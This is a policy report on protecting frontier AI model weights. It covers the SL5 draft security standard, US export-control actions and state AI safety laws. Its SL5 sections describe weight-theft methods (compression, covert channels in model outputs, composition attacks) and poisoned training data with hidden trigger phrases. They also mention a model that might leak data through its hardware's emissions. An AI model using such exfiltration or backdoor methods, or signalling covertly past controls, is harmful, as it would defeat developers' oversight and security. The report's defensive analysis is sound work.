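RAND leaves defense against states to the levels above Security Level 3. The most detailed design for the highest level, SL5, is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group. The group wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it, but it isn't asking them to switch now.

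About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-center operators. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the text. The draft standard is voluntary. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives June 4, 2026 as the date of the latest update, which is still numbered 0.1.

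### The assumed attacker

The draft is designed to counter attackers in RAND's OC5 class, which means about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use a state's infrastructure and the access its agencies have built up over decades, which might include a foothold at a supplier gained long before the operation began.

The SL5 draft standard is meant mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. It assumes that such a company will get more value from using its models for in-house research than from serving customers. Much of the design depends on this assumption, because a company can cut its best model off from the internet if the model works mainly for its own researchers, but not if the company relies on customers' subscriptions.

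Each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to count as "covered", so two companies with similar models could decide differently. The draft also protects the research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. It protects the data that goes into models, which an attacker could poison, and the models' outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation. Many of its defenses against states would also hinder a misbehaving model, but the draft leaves measures specific to that threat for a later version.

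### Why the draft starts with buildings and chips

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. For each control it selects, it reprints NIST's text, adds guidance and fills in some of the blanks. For dual authorization, it names operations on covered models and on the encryption keys that protect them. For operations on weights, it requires one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian. The draft uses the overlay format because high-security organizations already use SP 800-53, and an overlay shows them only what is new.

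The June edition of the draft has 43 controls, according to Thiergart and colleagues. RAND's set for SL3 has 262, although it addresses a much weaker attacker. The numbers aren't comparable, because developers are also expected to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. A company that implemented only the 43 could have excellent shielded rooms but badly out-of-date software. The full version is to be based on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud standard for secret information.

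The draft begins with the measures that take years. A developer has to design a shielded building before it pours the concrete, and a chip company has to add security features before it sends a design to the factory. A developer that waits until attackers would spend a billion dollars to steal its model can get neither in time. But starting early means paying for buildings and negotiating with chip makers years before the developer knows whether it will need SL5.

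### Weight enclaves on a closed network

The developer does its training, research and internal deployment on an "SL5 Network" that has no connection to any outside network. This network can span several sites, including city offices, so researchers don't have to move to a remote data center. Traffic between sites passes through two layers of encryption, using devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

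Within this network, weight enclaves hold the machines that work directly on covered weights, whether for training, fine-tuning, answering requests, or studying a model's inner workings. Each enclave must stay inside a single facility, and no network connection may directly join two enclaves.

Suppose a researcher wants to try a new fine-tuning method. She can write the code and test it on a weaker model in the wider SL5 Network, but the company has to test and sign the code before it can run on the covered weights. She can't open an interactive session in the enclave and adjust the code as she goes, as many researchers like to do. Experiments that models write and run also stay outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges. These restrictions will slow research down, but they also mean that a spy who takes over her workstation can't simply run a program that reads the weights.

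### How long a theft would take

The draft's most distinctive control is a hardware cap on how much data can leave an enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever method they used. The cap has to be in hardware because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit. The cap works even if nobody notices the intruder, which matters against attackers who can hide for years.

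The draft doesn't give a number for the cap, so these speeds are only illustrations. A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Sending that file out would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief who first compresses the weights to 4 bits per parameter cuts the 185 days to about 46. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that a thief could compress them much further because, unlike a developer, a thief doesn't need the compressed copy to run efficiently and can repair the damage later with more training. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters to little more than 1 bit per parameter. After repair training on about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training used, its accuracy on a standard test was 1.6 percent lower. They suspect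 that larger models compress even better, but their evidence is how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, which is weaker than a test of a repaired model.

A slower theft gives the developer more chances to catch it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so a thief who needs *T* days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The last column of the table uses *p* = 1 percent, chosen only for illustration.

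| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 16% |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 63% |
| 1 | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 89% |

If compression to 1 bit works on frontier models, a developer would have to lower its cap to about 62 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem, to keep the full 185 days. A cap that looked safe when the developer built the enclave may therefore become too loose even if the equipment doesn't change.

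The cap also protects only large files. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart pointed out that a valuable training method can be a few lines of code. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy out a megabyte of code in eight seconds. The cap also does not stop a technician from carrying out a storage drive, so the draft's rules on buildings and staff are necessary too.

### Serving customers

As written, the draft rules out serving the public from the SL5 Network, because no part of the network may be publicly accessible. A developer could sell a weaker model from its ordinary data centers and keep its strongest model for its own use. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could continue answering requests at SL5 at all.

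If a later version of the standard allowed a narrow public connection of, say, 1 megabit per second, that connection could carry 10.8 gigabytes a day. Brown and colleagues use a figure of ten pages a day for a text-only customer, which is about 30 kilobytes, so the connection could serve about 360,000 such customers. That would be enough for the staff of a very large company but not for a popular chatbot. A one-megabyte picture would use as much of the daily capacity as the text for 33 people.

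Developers can also reduce how much text leaves the enclave. Many models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and the draft suggests removing these before the answer is sent out. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, this cuts the outgoing text by 95 percent. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a more radical arrangement in which a weaker model outside the enclave sends questions to the strongest model, receives answers of only a few bits, and writes the full reply.

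A thief can also hide stolen data in any service's legitimate answers. Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who controls the server and collects the hidden data through fake customer accounts. If the thief has 1,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what each one receives, the 500-gigabyte copy would take more than 450 years at 30 kilobytes of text per account per day, but only five days at a gigabyte of video. A developer therefore can't rely on the cap to protect its best model if that model streams video to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only in reply to an incoming request, and checking who the customers are to make fake accounts harder to obtain.

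### Training across several sites

The cap restricts training even more. When two sites train one model together, each calculates an adjustment to every weight, and they combine their adjustments before continuing. For the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, one full set of adjustments is another 2 terabytes, which would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit per second and over four hours at 1 gigabit per second. Ordinary training combines adjustments at every step, for many thousands of steps.

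The draft requires developers to move any data above the cap on encrypted physical media. A courier who takes 2 terabytes to another site in six hours matches a connection of about 740 megabits per second, but the sites can't wait six hours after each training step. The draft proposes one speculative solution, in which sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) exchange their adjustments to the model once a day by courier. It acknowledges that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule.

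They would relax it if they were confident that a long-distance connection could withstand an attack by a state, but they doubt that even several certified encryption devices in a row would be enough. The government and its contractors can use stronger devices certified by the National Security Agency, but a private company can't normally get these without government cooperation. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, from the web edition, still lists the problem as unsolved.

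### Rooms built for secrets

The draft takes its building rules from ICD 705, the directive for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Everything connected to the SL5 Network must be inside a "Red Zone" enclosed by continuous walls, floor and ceiling. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allows windows only where a safety code requires them. The walls must block sound and radio signals, and equipment must condition the power supply, because small changes in a power line can reveal what a computer is doing.

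People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Only staff in the highest vetting tier may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A technician who comes to repair a cooling pump needs an escort for the whole visit.

The machines that process covered weights also go into shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, letting through one ten-billionth of the power. The shielding guards against outside eavesdroppers and against an advanced model that might send out messages by varying its machine's emissions. The draft leaves open whether AI racks need the full 100 decibels.

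The draft lets the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government accreditor, certify the building. Either one has a strong incentive to approve it if their employer has spent billions of dollars on the site and is waiting to open it. The authors themselves ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

### Vetting without the government

The draft uses five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, in place of government clearances. A job's level depends on how much access it gives to covered models and critical systems.

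| Level | How the company checks people | What they agree to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The form, with closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and their references | Also giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring | Also special rules for weight custodians and restrictions after they leave |

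Everyone fills in a form modeled on the questionnaire for government clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But it can check the answers only against records it may lawfully see, so someone who hides a relationship with a foreign intelligence service has a good chance of passing. The authors call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they don't know whether it is strong enough. Dual authorization is partly meant to compensate for this, since a spy who passes the checks still needs a second person's approval.

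The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* contains a later version of the control, which gives developers two options. A developer can use the five levels alone, or it can enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates its staff. The partnership gives the strongest assurance, but it may require new legal authority and could be slow. Thiergart argued in 2025 that US clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that developers can't replace the many non-citizens on their technical staff.

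State law also complicates the private path. The SL5 draft standard leaves open how much monitoring California and Illinois would allow, and it offers no agreed way to screen staff in foreign offices as rigorously. A developer might therefore have its weakest checks on the people whose pasts are hardest to verify.

### Hardware protection and attestation in 2026

Even a well-vetted technician may have physical access to the machines, so the draft also tries to protect the weights from whoever runs the computer. An accelerator plugs into an ordinary computer, called the host, which supplies it with data. In the draft's design, weights reach the accelerator encrypted. Only the accelerator decrypts them, and it encrypts any data again before the host can read it. The accelerator blocks the host from reading its memory, even if an attacker has full control of the host. Data passing between accelerators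 is also encrypted.

Before a system hands over the weights, it needs to know that it is dealing with a genuine accelerator. Remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the fingerprint with that key.
3. The system that holds the weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
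4. If both are correct, it sends the weights in a form that only this chip can decrypt.

A counterfeit chip, or a real one with altered firmware, should fail at the third step.

Commercial accelerators offered only part of this in 2026. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators relied on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who breaks into that area may also defeat the accelerator's protection. Chip makers exclude physical attacks, such as opening the machine and attaching probes, from their security claims. Attestation was already useful against remote intruders, but SL5 is also supposed to stop an agent inside the data hall.

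Attestation also can't show that approved software is harmless in every combination. Much of a model's work is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights. If an attacker supplies a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the result is one column of the table. Each multiplication is a normal operation, but enough of them in the right order reveal all the weights. The SL5 draft standard calls this a composition attack and says that current products don't prevent it.

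The SL5 draft standard describes two possible remedies. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence, without having to trust the host's processor. A developer could instead join many operations into one larger program, verify that program, and allow nothing smaller to run. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes software harder to write, especially for researchers who constantly try new things. The draft leaves open whether either remedy would work for ordinary training and research.

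Developers can't add the missing hardware features later, so they need to persuade chip makers to include them while the next chips are still being designed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers among the participants, which should help. The draft also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* puts this kind of hardware protection, and a separate tamper-resistant module for storing weights, among the ten most important areas for further work.

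### Poisoned data

A closed network still needs training data and software from outside, and either could carry an attack. A state could plant documents on the web that teach a model to write subtly flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears. The draft requires all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area while automated tools screen it. Staff review flagged items, and the company records which tool version checked which data so it can recheck the data when the tools improve.

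The SL5 draft standard acknowledges that the best available detection tools are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. A planted document can look ordinary, and the phrase that triggers the bad behavior may mean nothing to anyone except the attacker. The draft requires developers to invest in detection research, but that research may not succeed. A developer could therefore keep its weights secret and still train a model that a foreign state has sabotaged. If that model does the company's own research, as the draft anticipates, the damage could spread to its successors.

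### A national SL5 program and the doubts about it

In several places the draft says that a private company may need the government's help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the government at the center of the effort. Nevo, who helped write the RAND report that defined the five levels, argues in the proposal that companies won't buy enough security on their own, because outsiders bear most of the harm and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't.

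The White House would coordinate the program over two to three years. Agencies would share anti-tampering technology they have so far kept from industry, fund methods for proving software secure, and help developers vet staff. Every quarter, teams from the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems far harder than any commercial tester could, attacking them with previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

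The proposal's largest item is a set of secure data centers. The government would first study whether an SL5 site is feasible, then build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

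IFP says developing these options doesn't in itself slow AI down. That is true of the research and the pilots, but a developer that moved its work into such a site would face the draft's caps and code checks. The proposal also leaves open whether anyone would have to use the sites.

Nobody has shown that SL5 can work, and some of RAND's experts doubted that any defense could. IFP says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. Thiergart herself called the goal "really, really hard", though she was sure defenders could at least make attacks much more expensive.

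The doubts apply more to vetting and data screening than to the hardware cap. If the cap works and data has no other way out, it limits how much an attacker can steal, however skilled they are. Vetting and data screening depend on people and software spotting someone who has years to prepare a disguise, and more money probably won't make either reliable. A state that can't steal the weights over the network would presumably target the staff or the training data instead.

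*AI Security Priorities* therefore also calls for a national strategy to deter states from trying. The government would decide in advance how to respond to a theft of weights, for instance with sanctions, and would announce enough of its plan to worry an attacker. It can usually work out who carried out a major cyber operation but often struggles to prove it in public. Brown and colleagues tested hiding a watermark in a model's weights, which could help with such proof by identifying a stolen copy if investigators get hold of one. They may never get one if the state runs the model only in its own secret facilities.

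## Export controls and other federal powers that need no contract

A company can avoid security baselines that depend on a government contract by declining the contract, but export law applies either way. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president, acting mainly through the Commerce Department, regulate technology exports to protect national security and support foreign policy. The department keeps a list of controlled items, can require a license to send them abroad, and investigates civil and criminal violations, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains.

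In 2025 the government used this power to write a security baseline for frontier model weights held abroad, but it abandoned the baseline before anyone had to comply. In 2026 it used the power to order restrictions on two Anthropic models, which led the company to switch them off for almost three weeks.

### A license requirement for closed weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule. It restricted exports of AI chips and would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. In the preamble to the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could support cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

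The rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models (those with unpublished weights). The threshold was 10^26 operations (individual calculations) during training. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would reach it in about 46 days.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule exempted closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. BIS would judge power by the number of training operations. If it took 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 needed no license. The comparison used an aggregate of common benchmarks, so a model unusually good at hacking but average elsewhere might have been exempt.

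BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a license to export controlled weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse a license if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in the listed places could export without a license under an exception, but only if they kept the weights in a facility that met BIS's security conditions and was outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China.

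The license requirement also covered weights, including fine-tuned and compressed versions, that a foreign company trained abroad in a data center with controlled chips. A French developer could therefore have come under the rule without dealing with a US agency.

### The security conditions for weights abroad

Suppose a US developer had wanted to keep a copy of its weights in Brazil to serve customers there. Brazil wasn't one of the listed partners, but the developer could have used the exception because its headquarters was in the United States. The Brazilian data center would have had to comply with NIST's SP 800-53 in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High" and implement nine additional controls from the NIST catalog.

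BIS also required the data center to follow the National Security Agency's guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, parts of the Pentagon's building criteria for rooms that hold highly sensitive intelligence, and an insider-threat guide from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Subject | Condition | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Additional controls | Nine, including penetration tests of the building | Dual authorization isn't one of the nine |
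| Storage | Weights on dedicated devices that hold no other organization's data | How many employees may read the weights |
| Outgoing data | A monitored limit on every interface that gives access to the weights | The total across all interfaces |
| Building | No windows in the main server areas; guard patrols or an intrusion alarm | What an authorized technician may do inside |
| Staff | Vetting for unescorted access, including past work for China's government or military | How to find work that an applicant conceals |
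| Assessment | An accredited FedRAMP assessor attests to compliance with the NIST controls every year | Changes between assessments |

The rule also required data centers to treat advanced weights and secret training methods as information rated "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Unlike FedRAMP, which rates only the agency's data, BIS rated the weights themselves, so they qualified for protection even if the data center held no government data.

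The data center had to cap each interface's outgoing data at the rate the interface needed for its legitimate purpose. If that rate would let a thief extract the weights through the interface within six months, the interface could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning.

Sending a 2-terabyte file over six months takes a speed of about 1 megabit per second, but the rule didn't specify whether to allow for compression. The six-month test also applied to each interface separately, so ten interfaces just below that speed could together send the full file in about 18 days.

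Data-center operators who wanted to import large numbers of chips without individual licenses had to meet the same conditions. They also had to show, under criteria taken from the program for classified contractors, that they were free of control or influence by China and certain other countries. They had to cooperate with BIS audits, and BIS could revoke their status. Unlike RAND's levels, the conditions didn't specify which attackers a compliant data center should be able to stop.

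The larger gap was that BIS attached the storage conditions only to weights held outside the United States, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg point out. The developer in our example could have secured its Brazilian copy to the FedRAMP High baseline while keeping its master copy on a poorly protected server in Virginia, where a foreign intelligence service would have gone after it instead.

### Withdrawal in 2025 and replacement in 2026

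Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 15, 2026 to meet the main security conditions. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. It argued that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries. No data center had to meet the security conditions, so there is no record of what they cost or whether they worked.

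In May 2026, GAO found that the announcement had left the rule legally in effect, because Commerce hadn't completed the formal steps to remove it. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. For companies trying to comply, however, the announcement appeared to restore the earlier rules, according to Baker McKenzie. The license requirement for weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, though Commerce had promised not to enforce it.

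The first attempt at a replacement was a draft chip export rule that would have required foreign operators of very large clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure (Tom's Hardware, *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). Commerce withdrew the draft in March 2026.

A formal replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed ECCN 4E091, the special status for data-center operators, and the exception that contained the storage conditions. The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Exporters must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers.

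None of the rule's main provisions, as Holland & Knight lists them, would protect weights from theft. The rule could make stolen weights less useful, because a Chinese company would find it harder to rent enough foreign computing power to serve a popular model. A small team that wanted the model for hacking would need far less computing power, and a state could use chips it already has.

### The Fable 5 order

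On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

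In an announcement quoted by the newsletter Confluence (2026), Anthropic described an export control directive from a government "citing national security authorities". The Commerce Department can sometimes impose a license requirement on a particular company by notifying it, without first writing an industry-wide rule. The November 2026 chip rule includes such a power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

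The shutdown lasted nineteen days according to De Mooy (2026), *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, so service returned on June 30 or July 1, depending on whether June 12 counts as the first day. De Mooy criticizes the government for acting without published criteria or a defined path to reinstatement. Other developers therefore have little guidance on how to avoid a similar order or get one lifted.

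The episode shows that the federal government can restrict access to a frontier model within hours, whether or not the developer has a contract. It is much weaker evidence that the government can impose a security baseline. As Khawam describes it, the order concerned who could use the models. It didn't require Anthropic to move the weights, encrypt them or let fewer employees read them. A spy who already had access to Anthropic's servers could have kept copying files throughout the nineteen days.

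In principle, Commerce could attach security conditions to a license. For example, it could let a developer serve foreign customers if an outside assessor confirmed that the master copy of its weights was secure. Nearly every frontier developer has foreign customers, so such a condition might cover almost the whole industry. Unlike the Diffusion rule's storage conditions, it could also apply to weights in the United States.

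But this plan depends on treating access to a hosted model as an export. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives text, while the weights stay where they are. The AI Diffusion rule's guidelines for data centers said access to models through an API wasn't prohibited. BIS had also advised for years that providing computing capacity isn't subject to the export regulations because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

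That advice was about renting computers rather than using models, but the reasoning is similar. WilmerHale says that the November 2026 rule appears to expand BIS's authority over such services, and that BIS had earlier supported a bill to grant it that authority. A developer that objected to security conditions on a license could therefore argue in court that the government never had the power to require the license.

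### Domestic files, foreign staff and published weights

A developer that trains a model in Texas, stores the weights there and lets only Americans use them exports nothing, so export law gives the government no obvious way to tell the developer how to guard them. If a foreign hacker copies the weights, the hacker has moved controlled technology abroad, but the developer hasn't knowingly sent anything. The law might punish the hacker, who is probably out of reach, without requiring the developer to have had better security.

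Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a **deemed export**. A developer could therefore need a license to let a researcher from India on a temporary work visa open a controlled weight file in San Francisco. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under this rule, so it would affect fewer people than a security clearance requirement, since clearances normally require citizenship.

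The Diffusion rule exempted permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the listed partner countries. A foreign researcher on the permanent staff of such a company could have read the weights without a license, but a visiting academic might have needed one. The exemption spared developers a great deal of disruption, but removed one of the few ways export law could have limited access to weights inside the United States.

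As Khawam describes it, the June 2026 order had no such exemption. Taken literally, "any foreign person" includes foreign engineers on Anthropic's own staff. A developer under a lasting order like this would need to know exactly who can read its weights, which is a useful control. But it could still give access to thousands of US citizens, any of whom could be a disgruntled insider.

Publishing a model's weights removes them from export control. The Diffusion rule's security guidelines exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", and ECCN 4E091 didn't cover published models. A developer that needed permission to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could have posted them on a public website without it. The word "intentional" suggests that a developer whose weights leaked by accident couldn't use the exemption to excuse poor security. Khawam notes that after publication,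 export controls can work only at other points.

### The Defense Production Act reporting duty

The Biden administration also used the Defense Production Act, which doesn't depend on exports. The 1950 law helps the government secure goods and industrial capacity for national defense. Under this law, Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, very powerful models. Until Commerce set a different threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

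Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights, which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, how the companies protected the training process against sophisticated attackers, and the results of safety tests. These requirements applied even to a purely domestic weights file held by a company with no federal customers, which neither the contractor rules nor export law could cover.

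In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have turned the duty into quarterly reporting. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final, and Commerce did not complete it.

Even at full strength, the duty was only to report. A developer that kept its weights on researchers' laptops would have had to tell the government, but the order set no minimum standard. The reports might still have helped officials compare developers, warn the weakest ones and write a baseline. Companies might also have fixed embarrassing gaps before reporting them.

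The legal basis was open to doubt. The act lets the president collect information needed to administer it and to study whether industry can support national defense. The government had long used this power to survey particular industries, such as makers of aircraft parts. Supporters of the order argued that AI was becoming essential to defense, so officials needed to know whether the leading models were safe from theft. Critics said a permanent reporting duty for commercial software resembled regulation, which Congress hadn't authorized. No court settled the question before the order ended.

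The survey power in the Defense Production Act looks like the most defensible way to find out how developers protect weights without a new law, because asking questions about an important industry is close to what Congress allowed. It would be much harder to argue that this power lets the government require 262 controls. The act also lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defense orders. The government could try to include security terms in such an order, but a court might object if the real purpose was to regulate the company's commercial models.

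### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, President Trump's main order on frontier models, was signed on June 2, 2026, and gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and help arrange early access for organizations that defend critical infrastructure. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days of government access before release, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

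The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, releasing or distributing AI models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a license requirement on Fable 5. This was legally compatible with the order, which only declines to create a new licensing system and leaves the older export powers in place. Still, the promise of a voluntary approach gave developers less protection than it had seemed to.

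The Mondaq summary of the order lists many tasks for agencies, but none would require a developer to protect its own weights. The order tells CISA to issue binding cybersecurity directives, but these apply to civilian agencies. Agencies must also set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, with AI developers collaborating voluntarily. A developer could benefit if the clearinghouse finds a flaw in a program that guards its weights, but the summary mentions no requirement to install the fix.

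Early access could add to the security problem if the government receives a copy of the model for classified testing, because someone could then steal the weights from government machines too. Testing through the developer's own service avoids this risk because the weights stay where they are. A sensible framework would specify which method to use and how to protect any copy.

Outsiders can't check whether the framework does this because, according to Semafor, the White House doesn't plan to publish the details. De Mooy accepts that some technical findings should remain secret, but wants the government to publish the criteria for covered models, the time limits and the grounds for its decisions. She points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as encryption strength, with classified assessment methods.

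Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the process is. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would hurt them more, and she cites the two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 alongside the Fable 5 shutdown. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product for nineteen days may agree to a request that has no legal force. Officials could use the same pressure to ask for better weight security, but a developer can't plan a year of construction and hiring around requests they may change or drop without notice.

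De Mooy notes that an executive order can't create mandatory rules or penalties unless it uses powers Congress has already granted. The export and defense-production laws grant some relevant powers, but neither clearly authorizes a general security baseline for domestic model weights. Without a new federal statute, the states have had more room to act.

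## State laws and developers' own security plans

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they will secure their weights. The laws apply even without a government contract or an export. None of them sets a security baseline, so how well the weights are protected depends largely on what each developer chooses to promise. The legislature lists the subjects the plan must cover, the developer writes the plan, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't publish or follow its plan.

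### The same words in three laws

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including cybersecurity measures to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

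New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat that phrase exactly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. OpenAI has endorsed the pattern as the foundation of a de facto national standard and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

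The introductory wording differs slightly. California and Illinois require the plan to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each one. New York's attorney general would therefore have a somewhat better case against a developer that wrote only two vague sentences about protecting its weights.

The shared phrase covers both theft and tampering, whether by insiders or outsiders. SP 800-171, the contractor standard, barely addresses tampering, so the state laws are broader in this respect. But they don't specify how strong an attacker the measures should stop.

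None of the laws defines "unreleased" either. The better reading is that it covers weights the company hasn't published, because the adjective describes the weights and not the model. Selling access to a model over the internet doesn't publish its weights, since customers never receive them. But a developer that wanted a short plan could argue that the word covers only models it hasn't launched yet, and so leave out its most popular model.

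### Coverage, dates and penalties

All three laws require a plan only from a "large frontier developer". To qualify, a company must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the abandoned export rule. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

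| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Plan required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
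| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then, developers must publish reports on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners and contacts and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The duty to have a plan, which is the part that covers weight security, starts a year later, as do the audits. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee) instead gives January 1, 2027 as the date from which developers must adopt safeguards for their weights. The delay probably matters little, since a developer that already publishes a plan for California can use much of it in Illinois.

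The revenue test leaves out some well-funded developers. A start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model above the threshold, but sold almost nothing last year, would not need a framework in any of the three states. It would still have to publish a short report about each model it deploys, with details such as the languages the model supports, and tell the state about serious incidents. Neither duty would require it to explain how it protects its weights, which could be as valuable to a thief as those of a competitor with more revenue.

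The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer that just meets the revenue test, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The laws also do not specify what counts as one violation. If 50 employees have access that the company's plan denies them, a court might count one violation or 50.

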